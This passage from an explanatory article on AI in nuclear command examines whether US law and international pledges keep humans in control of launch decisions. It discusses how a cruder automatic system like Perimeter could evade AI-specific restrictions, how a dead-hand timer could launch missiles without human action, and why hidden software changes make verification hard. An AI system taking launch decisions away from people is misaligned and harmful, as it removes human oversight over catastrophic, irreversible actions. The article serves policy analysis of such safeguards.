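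Section 1638 also protects "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. Pressing a button is a positive human action, so that phrase alone would not rule out the system. The section's reference to existing safeguards is a stronger basis for ruling it out, because American practice requires two people to act together, and replacing one of them with software would arguably compromise that safeguard. But the section is limited to what AI "should not" do, and it has no effect on Russia or China.

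Restrictions on AI may also miss simpler automatic systems. The US legal definition of AI, which Mineiro read out at the debate, describes a system that builds models from what it perceives and uses them to form options. Perimeter's fixed list of conditions may not meet that definition. If not, a government could get around a restriction on AI by building a cruder system. The 2022 and Biden–Xi wording avoids this problem because it requires human control whatever kind of machine is involved.

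The international pledges keep machines from taking launch decisions away from people, but they do not ensure that anyone can refuse a bad order. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) helps to explain this gap. It separates safeguards that protect a commander's control, such as authentication codes, from checks on the commander's own orders, such as a second person's consent. Commanders welcome the safeguards but often resist the checks.

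A pledge would have to be more specific to exclude a one-officer Perimeter. It could require that at least two people agree to a launch, that they have a source of information that does not pass through the AI, and that they be free to refuse. It would also have to ban any timer that launches the missiles if they do nothing.

### Could anyone check?

Perimeter shows how hard it would be to verify such a pledge. Outsiders tracked its missiles and interviewed its builders, but still could not establish whether a person had to make the final decision. An AI version would be even harder to judge, because engineers could change its software without altering anything visible to a satellite or a visitor.

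Kimball proposes that military officials report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and that independent auditors check their practices. He also wants talks on "firebreaks", which would block any AI-enabled action that led towards nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such dangers. These measures could work within a country whose legislature can demand secret evidence, but a rival government would have much less reason to believe the results.

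Conditions for international inspection are also poor. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball wrote in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty expired.

Inspectors could verify hardware more easily than software. A country could put two mechanical switches in the launch circuit, far enough apart to need two people, and let foreign inspectors trace the wiring. The inspectors could confirm that the switches worked that day, but not that engineers would leave them connected or that the country had no second launch circuit elsewhere.
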